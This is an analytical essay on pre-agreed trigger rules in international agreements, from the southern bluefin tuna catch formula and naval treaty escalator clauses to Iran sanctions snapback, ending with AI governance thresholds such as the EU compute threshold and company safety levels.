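The commission (CCSBT) struggled for almost a decade to agree on a total catch, as Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues recount in *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (2010). Scientists did not know how many fish were left or how quickly the stock could grow, and they disagreed about how to find out. According to the commission, its members also had no agreed way of turning scientific advice into a catch limit. A country that wanted to catch more could therefore point to a more optimistic assessment.

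In 2002 the commission started work on a management procedure, a set of pre-agreed rules for adjusting the catch limit as new monitoring data arrive. It adopted the first one, the Bali Procedure, in 2011 and used it for the fishing years 2012 to 2020. The current one, the Cape Town Procedure, dates from October 2019 and has applied since 2021.

The tuna formula, like the Colorado River schedule, is an event trigger applied at regular intervals. Under the river schedule, a single forecast determines which fixed cut from a table applies, while the tuna formula multiplies the existing catch limit by a number that depends on three kinds of data.

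The first is the number of two-year-old fish, which scientists estimate by gene-tagging. They take a tiny tissue sample from thousands of young fish and release them alive. A year later they sample three-year-olds from the commercial catch and look for matching DNA. Fewer matches imply a larger population. They tagged 6,295 fish in 2018, sampled 11,980 a year later and found 66 matches, so their estimate was 6,295 × 11,980 ÷ 66, or about 1.14 million two-year-olds. The estimate is ready about two years after the first samples are taken.

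Scientists estimate the number of adults from family relationships. They compare DNA from adults landed in Indonesia, near the spawning grounds, with DNA from three-year-olds caught off southern Australia. Each adult is more likely to be a given juvenile's parent when the adult population is small, so many matches mean few adults. By 2025, scientists had found 119 parent-offspring pairs in 197 million comparisons, according to *Running the Cape Town Procedure for 2025* (Hillary, Preece and Davies, 2025). They also look for half-siblings among the juveniles.

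The last input is the catch rate of Japanese longline vessels, which is the number of southern bluefin they catch per 1,000 hooks. A statistical model adjusts this rate for where and when the vessels fish.

The commission chose the formula's settings to give a 50 per cent chance that the stock would reach 30 per cent of its original spawning level by 2035. It also lists an older goal, a 70 per cent chance of reaching 20 per cent by the same year. Besides the 3,000-tonne maximum change, the formula has a 100-tonne minimum, so quotas are not adjusted for trivial differences.

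### Trying out formulas on simulated fish

Before the commission adopted either procedure, its scientists tested several candidates on simulated tuna populations. They built a set of computer models, each a plausible version of the real stock, which produced the sort of imperfect survey data that scientists might collect. They ran each candidate formula on those data, removed the resulting catch from the simulated population and repeated this for later years. They could then see how often the stock recovered, including in models where the data were misleading.

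The scenarios for testing the Bali Procedure ranged from pessimistic to optimistic about both the stock and the data, according to Hillary, Preece and colleagues (2015) in *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks*. No other body managing an international tuna stock had adopted such a thoroughly tested procedure before. The models for the Cape Town Procedure also included plausible amounts of illegal and unreported fishing.

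The tests let members argue about how a formula behaves instead of about this year's catch. No country could pick a formula to get a particular limit in a particular year, because nobody knew what later surveys would show. The members also divide the total by fixed percentages, so a cut or an increase affects them all in proportion. A country in urgent need of fish could still see that a cautious formula would hurt it more in the early years, but the members had much less to fight over than in a negotiation about next year's quota.

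The commission adopted its first procedure nine years after work on it began. It now allows two to three years to develop a replacement, but that work starts with tested models and long series of data.

### The 2025 calculation

In 2025 scientists ran the formula to set the limit for 2027 to 2029. The structure is simple:

New limit = old limit × (1 + catch-rate term + adult term) × young-fish factor

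| Input | Value in 2025 | Range in which it changes nothing | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two-year-olds** (recent average) | 1.83 million | 1 to 2.6 million | Factor of 1 |
| **Catch rate** (index, four-year average) | 1.99 | 0.45 to 1.42 | +0.36132 |
| **Adults** (trend) | Just above the minimum growth rate | None while the stock is rebuilding | +0.00841 |

The average for young fish gives more weight to years with more DNA matches. This mattered in 2025, because the newest estimate, 2.62 million, was just above the upper threshold but was based on only 14 matches. The weighted average stayed well inside the range, so it had no effect on the catch limit.

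The catch rate was 1.40 times its upper threshold. While the stock is still rebuilding, the formula multiplies the excess by 0.9, which gives 0.36. Adding the small contribution from the adults produces a multiplier of 1.36973. The old limit was 20,647 tonnes, so without the cap it would have risen by 7,634 tonnes, or 37 per cent. The cap reduced the increase to 3,000 tonnes, for a new limit of 23,647.

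Nearly all the increase came from the catch rate. Without it, the other data would have raised the limit by only about 174 tonnes. But the cap made the result less sensitive to errors, because the four-year average could have been almost 18 per cent lower and the limit would still have risen by the full 3,000 tonnes.

The wide ranges in the table have the same effect as hysteresis. The catch-rate index has to fall from 1.42 to below 0.45 before it pushes the limit down instead of up, so ordinary fluctuations do not move the limit back and forth. Once the adult data show that the stock has reached its target, the multiplier drops from 0.9 to 0.005, and a reading as high as the one in 2025 would have almost no effect on the limit.

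The formula also responds more strongly to a fall in the number of young fish than to a rise. If their average number fell to half the lower threshold, the young-fish factor would be about 0.35, a cut of nearly two thirds. If it rose to twice the upper threshold, the factor would be only 1.19. The cap weakens this caution because it limits cuts as well as increases. If the number of young fish collapsed, a catch limit of 23,647 tonnes would fall by 3,000 tonnes, or 13 per cent, and the next reduction would come three years later.

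The response lag can be longer still. The 2025 calculation used data from young fish tagged no later than 2023 and catch rates up to 2024 to set a limit that starts in 2027. Suppose the number of two-year-olds had collapsed in 2024. If the three-year cycle continues, the estimate for 2024 would first enter the formula in 2028 and affect catches in 2030, six years after the collapse. Hillary and colleagues note that southern bluefin populations change more slowly than those of tropical tuna, which makes such a delay easier to tolerate. To respond faster, the members depend on an override.

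### The override for exceptional circumstances

Every year, the commission's scientific committee checks whether conditions have moved outside those covered by the simulations. Under CCSBT's rules, the committee considers the data, the biology of the stock, changes in fishing, and whether catches have exceeded the limit. A survey result outside the range containing 95 per cent of the simulated results may count as an exceptional circumstance. Missing data may also count if scientists cannot run the formula without them.

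If the committee finds exceptional circumstances, it must assess their severity in the same year. It can advise the members to keep the limit and collect more data, to review the formula, or to change the limit immediately. If the danger is that catches are too high, the formula's result is treated as a maximum under the committee's guidelines, and an urgent stock assessment helps determine how far below it to set the limit. The commission makes the final decision.

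The rules forbid using the override for "tinkering" with the limit. Without this restriction, members could reopen the limit whenever they disliked a result, and they would soon be back to negotiating it every year.

The committee has found exceptional circumstances several times, but none of the cases in the commission's documents led to a different catch limit. In 2012 the result of an aerial survey of young fish was very low, on the border of the simulated range. The scientists had already tested the Bali Procedure against runs of poor reproduction, so they recommended more analysis but no cut. In 2020 the pandemic and poor fishing prevented the tagging of young fish. The formula could still run because it gives a missing year no weight.

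A more worrying case came in 2025, when the Japanese catch-rate index was at its highest since the series began in 1969. In *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* (2025), Preece, Davies and Hillary placed it at the edge of the simulated range and gave reasons to doubt it. The Japanese fleet now fishes in fewer places and months, so the statistical model has to estimate catch rates for areas the vessels did not visit, and those estimates had been high for three years running. Vessels may also have started keeping more small fish as their quotas grew, which would raise the index without any increase in the stock.

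This concern had a precedent in 2020, when scientists traced an unusually high point in the index to the way the model handled missing data, according to CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025).

The committee still recommended the full increase. A year later, it decided that the newest catch rate was high enough to be an exceptional circumstance, but it left its advice unchanged because the trend was positive and the risk to the stock was low. That reasoning is partly circular, because the reliability of the trend was itself in doubt.

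Other evidence supported the increase. CCSBT reports that the 2026 stock assessment put fishing pressure at only about 55 per cent of the level that would produce the largest sustainable catch. Members had also caught less than they were allowed, reporting a total of 18,891 tonnes in 2025. The assessment is not a fully independent check, because it too uses the Japanese catch rates, but it also draws on the family data from adults and juveniles. The increase was probably safe, but the episode shows how hard it is for a committee to invoke an override when a reading pleases everyone.

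In 2024 the members themselves caused another of the exceptional circumstances by cutting the gene-tagging budget for 2025 and 2026. The cut changed how often, and possibly on what scale, scientists would count young fish. *Impacts of changes to the gene-tagging program* (2025) explains that the commission was then no longer using the procedure it had tested. Preece and colleagues warned that the commission would need a new formula if the changes continued, because earlier tests had shown that data on young fish were essential.

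In 2025 the scientific committee strongly recommended reinstating the programme and giving it long-term funding, according to CCSBT. The committee's chair attributed the cut to budget constraints, and there is no sign that anyone wanted to weaken the formula, but the cut could still weaken it. The Bali Procedure had already lost one of its inputs when the commission suspended the aerial survey. An agreement that relies on a formula therefore needs secure funding for measurements, because otherwise the parties can disable the trigger without voting against it.

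The procedure also includes a scheduled review every six years, in which the committee decides whether the formula is still on course or needs replacing. At the next review, in 2027, the committee will also consider whether the commission could save money with smaller or less frequent surveys.

### What the members still negotiate

The commission's original resolution requires members to use the procedure "to guide" the total catch, so they still have to adopt the result, which is normally easy. In Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025), Glen Holmes of the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American research and advocacy organisation, calls the southern bluefin procedure the "gold standard" for tuna.

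The division of the catch is more contentious. CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) lists shares of about 36 per cent each for Japan and Australia and less than 6 per cent for Indonesia. The increase for 2027 would therefore give Japan and Australia another 1,067 tonnes each, but Indonesia only 173. In 2025 Indonesia asked for a larger share and did not get what it wanted.

The commission had planned to set the new total catch limit that year, but the members waited until October 2026, when they adopted it together with the national shares and amended their resolution on allocation. The delay did no harm because the new limit was not due to start until 2027, but it shows that an argument about shares can delay a total that nobody disputes.

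The members have other ways to ease such disputes, none of which changes the total that the formula produces. Japan voluntarily transfers small amounts of its quota to Indonesia and South Africa, and the commission gave Indonesia an extra allowance of 130 tonnes a year until the end of 2026. It also required Indonesia to give up 91.3 tonnes a year to make up for an earlier overcatch.

### How much of the recovery belongs to the formula

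The table shows the limits since 2015 and the assessments of the stock's reproductive output, a measure that gives more weight to older fish because they breed more successfully.

| Fishing years | Total limit (tonnes a year) | Stock compared with its unfished level |
|---|---|---|
| **2015–2017** | 14,592 | – |
| **2018–2020** | 17,647 | 20% in 2020 |
| **2021–2023** | 17,647 | 23% in 2023 |
| **2024–2026** | 20,647 | 28% in 2026 |
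| **2027–2029** | 23,647 | – |

The first figure is the sum of the national quotas published by ASBTIA, an Australian tuna industry association, and the official total may have been slightly higher. The estimate for 2026 has an uncertainty range of 21 to 37 per cent. According to CCSBT, the stock should reach the 30 per cent target by 2028, seven years early.

The formula probably doesn't account for all of this recovery, since the stock reached its low point in 2009 and the first catch limit under the formula applied in 2012. CCSBT describes the Bali Procedure as having "presided over" a rise from about 5 per cent of the original spawning stock in 2010 to about 20 per cent in 2020. The 2020 assessment, which used reproductive output throughout, shows a less steep recovery, from a low point of 10 per cent.

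Two earlier changes may have done more to stop the decline. The members had already cut their catches through ordinary negotiation, and analysts had used market data to estimate how much tuna longline vessels were catching without reporting it. The correction that CCSBT applies puts the true longline catch at 2.66 times the reported catch in 1994, the worst year, and 1.75 times in 2004. If the 2004 figure is right, ending the unreported fishing would have reduced the real longline catch by about 43 per cent, even with no change in the official limit.

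The ages of the fish also support this conclusion. All fish aged ten or older in 2020 had hatched by 2010, before the commission adopted any formula. The formula's catch limits affected how many of those fish survived to breed, but not how many had hatched.

A catch limit can also work without a formula. Pons (2016) compared the management of tuna and billfish stocks and found that biomass grew fastest in those with limits on total catch. This is evidence for catch limits in general, whether the parties calculate or negotiate them.

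The formula probably helped by protecting the recovery once it had begun. When a stock starts growing, every fleet wants to catch more immediately. The southern bluefin limit rose by about 41 per cent between 2015–2017 and 2024–2026, but slowly enough for the stock to keep growing. Members who had once struggled to agree on any total accepted the formula's results for 2024 and 2027. Their record before 2011 gives little reason to think they would have managed the same restraint by negotiation.

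However, the catch limit has risen or stayed the same in every period since 2015, so the members have not had to accept a cut in that time. Mexico and the American states on the Colorado River, by contrast, had to give up water four months after a low forecast. If the formula produces a limit 3,000 tonnes lower, the members will have to adopt that cut themselves and then enforce it on their own fleets.

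## Arms limits that loosen: the naval treaties of the 1930s and the Iran nuclear deal

The southern bluefin catch limit can rise when the fish recover, and Mexico may receive extra Colorado River water when Lake Mead is high. Countries that limit their weapons may want a loosening trigger in case a rival builds more than they do. The London naval treaties of 1930 and 1936 let their parties exceed the limits if a country outside the treaties was building too much. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted United Nations sanctions, but a complaint from a single government could bring them back. Governments have used both mechanisms, and the results depended heavily on what the drafters had decided would happen if the parties failed to agree.

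### How a navy could exceed its limits

In the 1930 treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan capped the total tonnage of their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy stayed outside these caps, so Britain risked being held to its limits while they built more ships. Under Article 21, soon called the "escalator clause", a government that believed new construction by a country outside the caps materially affected its security could notify the other two of the increase it wanted and its reasons, and then build. The other two could make a proportionate increase in the same types of ship. They also had to consult, but the right to build did not depend on the outcome.

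Japan walked out of the conference that drafted the next treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936. It limited the size and guns of individual ships. A battleship could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 14 inches. The New Zealand General Assembly's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936) reproduces the full text, which includes several ways to loosen the limits:

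- Under Article 4, the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the earlier Washington naval treaty had not accepted 14 inches by 1 April 1937 at the latest.
- Under Article 6, a party could build cruisers above 8,000 tons if another country's cruisers threatened its security. Every other party then gained the same right.
- Under Article 24, a party at war could suspend its obligations.
- Article 25 applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the main limits.

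Article 25 was a slower version of the 1930 clause. A party that wanted to exceed the limits had to tell the others exactly by how much, and why. All the parties would then consult to try to keep any departures as small as possible. Three months after the first notice, every party could exceed the limits unless they had agreed otherwise. This freedom lasted until the treaty expired at the end of 1942, so the limits would not have tightened again even if the rival had scrapped its ship.

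The treaty also required each party to give the others four months' notice before starting a large warship, and to state the ship's size and guns. This gave the parties information about one another's plans but not about those of Japan, the country most likely to trigger the clause.

### Old destroyers in 1936

Britain used the 1930 clause in the last months of that treaty, when it was due to scrap old destroyers to bring its total down to 150,000 tons. According to a question in Parliament in June (Hansard, 1936), the United States and Japan were reluctant to discuss a British proposal to keep another 40,000 tons. In July Britain invoked Article 21 and announced that it would keep the extra ships.

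The Americans "very reluctantly" did the same, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). The newspaper report *Old Naval Vessels* says Japan decided to keep an extra 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines. Within about seven weeks, the extra tonnage had grown from Britain's 40,000 tons to roughly 107,000 tons across the three navies.

The ships were old, so this probably mattered little militarily. The British told the American ambassador that they did not find the submarines very alarming (Bingham, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*). The legal position was less clear, because Japan had responded to destroyers partly with submarines. The Americans suggested that Japan invoke Article 21 itself, and by December Japan was prepared to do so (Turner and Dooman, *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and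 Eugene H. Dooman*). When Britain invoked the clause again to keep five old cruisers, Japan kept one of its own and informed Washington on 29 December, two days before the treaty expired.

The expiry date explains much of this. A government won't want to scrap a usable ship in December if it can lawfully own one in January. The clause gave all three governments a legal way to keep such ships, and because each could match the others' increases, the loosening spread from Britain to the other two.

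### The battleship limit in 1938

The gun limit was the first limit in the new treaty to rise. Britain had planned to ask Japan to accept 14 inches, and to avoid any building that would lead others to invoke the escalator clause "and so bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", in the words of a telegram published by the US State Department. Japan did not accept, and the limit rose to 16 inches without a vote or a finding. The timing was awkward for designers. The United States fitted its North Carolina class with the larger guns, but the ships' armour could not withstand 16-inch shells, according to the encyclopedia article *Second London Naval Treaty*.

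Raising the displacement limit was harder, because the treaty powers needed grounds to claim that Japan was building or had authorised an oversized ship. On 5 February 1938 the British, American and French ambassadors in Tokyo delivered notes asking for information. The Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938) quotes the British note, in which Britain asked for a reply by 20 February. If Japan gave no satisfactory assurance, Britain would assume that Japan was exceeding the limits.

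Japan refused on 12 February, as Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament (Hansard 1938). It objected that its silence did not prove it was building oversized ships. Officials in Washington took the refusal as a challenge to an unlimited building race, according to the newspaper report *Details Refused*.

The assumption was correct. Three months before the notes, Japan had started building the battleship Yamato, designed to displace more than 60,000 tons. But Japan's refusal to answer suggested only that it had exceeded the limit, so the treaty powers had to negotiate a new one without knowing how large Japan's ships were.

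The United States gave formal notice around 1 April, according to *Naval Force*, another press report. France said it would stay within 35,000 tons unless another European country exceeded that limit. Japanese naval circles said Japan would have to build bigger ships if the others did, according to *Navy Strength*, although Japan was already building Yamato.

The treaty defined a month as thirty days, so the three months ended around 30 June. On that day the United States, Britain and France signed a protocol raising the limit to 45,000 tons, an increase of nearly 29 per cent. The protocol took effect at once and left the gun limit at 16 inches.

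Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that 45,000 tons was more than Britain had wanted but "the lowest figure on which agreement could be reached" (Hansard (1938)). Britain said that for the present it would build nothing above 40,000 tons and hoped other European navies would do the same. The United States, which began designing its 45,000-ton Iowa class that year, presumably wanted the higher limit.

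Other countries accepted the new limit too. Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain on the same day, and the Soviet Union did so in July, according to the Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938). Italy joined in December, as the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) records.

### Did the clause keep the treaty alive?

The treaty gave its parties no general right to withdraw before the end of 1942. Without Article 25, an American government that wanted to answer Japan with a 45,000-ton battleship would have had to break the treaty or persuade the others to amend it. Using the clause also did little damage to the treaty, since the protocol changed only one number and left in place the limits on aircraft carriers and submarines and the duty to announce new ships in advance. The British had feared that invoking the clause would make the whole system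 collapse, but it did not, at least in 1938.

The default in Article 25 probably helped produce this result. If the talks had failed, each party could have built battleships of any size. Britain disliked the 45,000-ton limit, but it would have disliked no limit even more. The default also weakened Britain's bargaining position, because a country that wanted large ships could wait for the three months to pass.

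However, the clause did not restrain Japan, which had caused the problem. Japan had no obligation to answer the notes, and the threat of larger American ships did not change its plans. The new limit was also high enough for the battleship that the United States went on to design, so it is unclear whether the limit prevented anyone from building anything. War began in Europe fourteen months later, leaving little time to find out, and the conference that the treaty had scheduled for 1941 never met.

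The clause therefore seems to have held together the countries that still wanted an agreement, though its use confirmed that the agreement had failed to control the one that did not. Keeping them together had some value, because a collapse could have started further arms races between them. But it was a much smaller achievement than limiting the naval rivalry in the Pacific, and nobody can say whether the United States, Britain and France would have raced one another without the agreement.

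### Why a veto could not save Iran's sanctions relief

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China, Germany and the European Union. The UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran over the programme from 2006 onwards. The American delegate told the Council that the deal would cut Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by two thirds and its enriched uranium by 98 per cent, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). A Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto it.

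Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, loosened the UN's restrictions in two stages. The sanctions would end once the UN Security Council received a positive report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The resolution would then expire on 18 October 2025, taking Iran's nuclear programme off the Council's agenda.

This left Western governments with an obvious problem. If Iran later broke the deal, restoring the sanctions would normally take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. The drafters got round this by changing the question on which the Council votes. The procedure, known as "snapback", has four steps:

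1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance".
2. A 30-day period begins.
3. The Council can use that period to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief.
4. If it does not, the earlier sanctions return automatically.

Russia cannot use its veto to keep the sanctions from returning, because the Council would be voting on a resolution to continue the relief. Russia would need that resolution to pass, and the United States, Britain or France could veto it. If the Council does not adopt one, the sanctions return, even without a vote. Lifting the sanctions took a resolution that all five permanent members could accept, but once a participant complained, the relief would end unless the Council agreed to continue it.

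Russia and China knowingly gave up this power when they voted for the resolution, which the Council adopted unanimously. The Russian delegate praised the resolution's "reliable filters" for resolving disagreements. In return, they got the sanctions lifted. Western governments might have refused to lift them if a veto could have made the relief permanent.

The procedure requires a complaint but no independent finding that it is justified. IAEA reports can supply the evidence, but the participant decides for itself whether Iran's conduct is serious enough to complain about. The 1936 naval treaty similarly left each party to decide whether its security required larger ships.

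### From notice to sanctions in 30 days

The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits on enriched uranium the next year. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, but most of the Council rejected the attempt because the United States had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany could have triggered snapback at any time but waited until August 2025, about six years after the first breaches, although the mechanism was designed to work in 30 days.

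One likely reason is that snapback had no smaller penalty for a smaller breach. Bringing back every earlier UN sanction would probably have destroyed what remained of the deal. The Colorado River schedule is much easier to use early because it cuts deliveries in steps.

The mechanism took 30 days and would expire on 18 October, so the European governments had to give notice by 18 September or lose it. This gave Iran a reason to hold out until that date passed.

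The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* describes what followed. The three governments gave notice in late August. On 19 September the Council voted against continuing sanctions relief, and later attempts to preserve it also failed. The UN considers the sanctions to have returned on 27 September, three weeks before the resolution was due to expire. They include an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and a freeze on financial assets.

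### The dispute over whether it happened

Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, so they denied that the sanctions had returned. They argue that the European governments lost the right to use snapback by violating the deal themselves, and that the American withdrawal caused the crisis. France replies that it never violated its obligations.

The two sides also disagree about the effect of the 18 October expiry date, which depends on whether the August notice was valid. If it was, the old sanctions had already returned by then, but if it was void, Resolution 2231 expired on schedule and the sanctions ended for good. *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*, from the Iranian news agency Mehr News, quotes the Chinese delegate Fu Cong as saying that the Council's consideration of the matter had ended. Britain maintains that the sanctions bind every UN member.

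Snapback contained no procedure for settling such a dispute. In practice, most of the Council has sided with the European governments. In March 2026 it voted 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, to go ahead with a meeting on Iran that Russia and China considered illegitimate. But that vote does not compel governments that reject the sanctions to enforce them.

Russia and China have also obstructed the bodies that oversee enforcement. The Council's Iran sanctions committee still had no chair in September 2026 because its members had not agreed on one. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the two countries had also rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts that monitors violations. On 17 September they vetoed an American draft to extend that panel's mandate for a year, although 11 members voted for it.

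The drafters made sure that a veto could not block the return of the sanctions, but monitoring still depended on ordinary votes and agreements. Restored sanctions can work without a UN panel, because governments enforce them through their own customs officers and banks. But governments that doubt the sanctions are in force have little reason to enforce them, and without the panel the Council has no independent experts to report on violations.

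The return of the sanctions did not settle the nuclear dispute either. France estimated in March 2026 that Iran had 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The United States and Israel had meanwhile attacked Iran, so it is impossible to isolate the sanctions' effect on Iran's behaviour.

### What happens when the parties disagree

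| | Naval treaty of 1936, Article 25 | Iran deal and Resolution 2231 |
|---|---|---|
| **What loosened** | Limits on warships, after a country outside the treaty exceeded them | UN sanctions, after a positive inspection report; the rest was to end on a fixed date |
| **Who could start the process** | Any party that thought its security required larger ships | Any participant in the deal that alleged serious non-performance |
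| **Time for talks** | Three months | 30 days |
| **Result without agreement** | Every party may exceed the limits | The earlier sanctions return |
| **Result in practice** | A higher limit, agreed as the period ended | Sanctions returned, but Russia and China reject them |

In both cases, one government could start a timed process, and the others could not prevent the consequence by refusing to agree. This makes the procedures much harder to block than the climate conferences, where deadlock usually leaves countries' obligations unchanged. However, the drafters chose opposite defaults. Failed talks would have freed the navies from their limits, while in Iran's case they restored the restrictions.

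The choice determines which side has to win support from other governments. In 1938 the governments that wanted a low limit had three months to persuade the others to accept one, and they had to settle for 45,000 tons. In 2025 Russia and China needed enough support to continue the sanctions relief, and they failed to get it. If the Iran deal had required a resolution to restore the sanctions, either country could have vetoed it.

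A restrictive default is not always better. Navies might never have accepted limits that kept binding them while a rival built whatever it liked, so the permissive default in Article 25 may have been necessary to get a treaty at all. Iran could accept the risk of snapback because it gained immediate sanctions relief, and its partners could grant that relief because they could take it back. Anyone proposing conditions for loosening limits on AI would also have to choose between a restrictive and a permissive default, and that choice may affect who is willing to sign.

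Even with a default, parties can also disagree over whether the triggering event took place. In 1938 the treaty powers agreed to treat Japan's silence as evidence. Japan had no vote on the consequence, whereas Russia and China had a vote on much of what followed snapback. Resolution 2231 would have been harder to obstruct if it had also named someone to rule on whether a notice was valid, and had arranged in advance for the committee's chair and the experts to take up their posts when the sanctions returned.

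## Reviews and thresholds in AI governance so far

No binding global agreement limits frontier AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit model capabilities. Governments have commissioned regular reports and arranged meetings, and the European Union has put a numerical threshold into law. The companies that build the models set the capability thresholds now in use. Two of those companies have acted on several of these thresholds since May 2025, so there is a short record of what happens when one is crossed.

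### Scientific reports and scheduled reviews

The main scientific review is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. About 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assess what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. They published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. Governments nominate advisers but do not approve the text.

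In October 2025 Bengio and his colleagues published the first of their "key updates". They explained that the field was moving too fast for a yearly report, and that important changes could happen within months or even weeks. They published another update, on safeguards, in November, and the second full report in February 2026.

The Montreal Protocol's panels report to a meeting that can tighten a binding schedule, but the AI report goes to governments that have no common obligations to tighten. It also contains no policy recommendations. Publishing it more often gives governments newer evidence but no reason to respond sooner.

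The United Nations set up a second process in August 2025, when the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve for three years and write an annual summary that may inform policy but not prescribe it. Governments discuss the panel's work at the Global Dialogue, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI. The United States, which has the leading AI companies, voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, before the process had produced anything.

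The European Union's scheduled reviews have more force because they concern a law. Article 112 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission several deadlines:

- Once a year, it must consider whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses of AI.
- By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on matters such as whether the system of supervision needs strengthening.
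- By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it must review the Act as a whole.

The first full review of the EU AI Act is due five years after the Act entered into force. ChatGPT was less than two years old when that period began. The Commission can propose amendments at any time, but the original Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law. This timetable may suit questions about institutions, such as whether the EU needs a new agency to enforce the Act. It is far too slow for deciding which new models need extra safeguards, and the drafters used an event trigger for that instead.

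### The European compute threshold

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross it, so the notice may be due before the model has been trained.

The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, though the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

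A developer whose model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. The threshold therefore mainly determines whether the developer has to justify an exemption or the Commission has to justify a designation. Because training compute is such an indirect indicator, this is a sensible compromise between the Colorado River's fixed steps and WHO's reliance on judgement.

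The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, for example when better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer calculations. The amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, which they can extend by another three. This is much quicker than passing a new law, and it resembles the Montreal parties' power to tighten controls on a listed chemical without ratification. But the Commission has to decide when a change is necessary, because the Act contains no formula for it. The Commission could also raise the threshold, which would free some models from the extra duties.

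Crossing the threshold adds duties of care but does not stop a company from training, selling or improving a model. The trigger applies only to developers that put their models on the EU market. It is still the firmest of the frontier AI triggers covered here, because companies cannot rewrite the rule if they dislike the consequences.

### What companies and governments promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define their own thresholds. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company was to describe when a model's risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and what it would do as a model approached that point. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies were to publish their plans before the next summit, in Paris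 in February 2025.

A day later, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks and to develop proposals for the Paris summit. That summit ended without shared thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even its general declaration.

Each AI company chooses what to measure, where the threshold lies, whether a model has crossed it and what follows. In the agreements on fish, water and ozone, the parties at least had to agree with one another on these choices. AI companies have more information about their own models than any government, so thresholds written by outsiders in 2024 might well have been worse. But a company may have to delay a product if its model crosses the threshold, and it does not have to convince anyone else that the model has not crossed it.

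### Thresholds that companies have crossed

The table lists the main cases in which Anthropic and OpenAI applied a higher level of safeguards.

| Date | Model | Level | Basis for the decision | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **May 2025** | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | AI Safety Level 3 (biological and similar weapons) | Precaution | Released it with stricter safeguards |
| **July 2025** | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High in biology | Precaution | Released it with stricter safeguards |
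| **February 2026** | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precaution | Released it with monitoring and vetted access to some uses |
| **September 2026** | OpenAI's Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Further evaluations | Released it with restricted cyber abilities |

Anthropic's threshold in May 2025 was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had been able to rule this out for earlier models but could not do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had reached the threshold. It therefore added filters to block help with such weapons and tightened security against theft of the model, for example by limiting how quickly data could leave its systems. Anthropic kept the option of relaxing these measures if further tests showed that the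 model was below the threshold.

OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later. Its "High" level in biology covers models that could give novices meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, could do this. It still trained the system to refuse dangerous requests and monitored its use for signs of weapons work. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

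The Astra case was different because OpenAI eventually made a positive finding. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded in early August, in what it called a preliminary assessment, that it could not rule out the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it believed Astra met the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had designated at that level.

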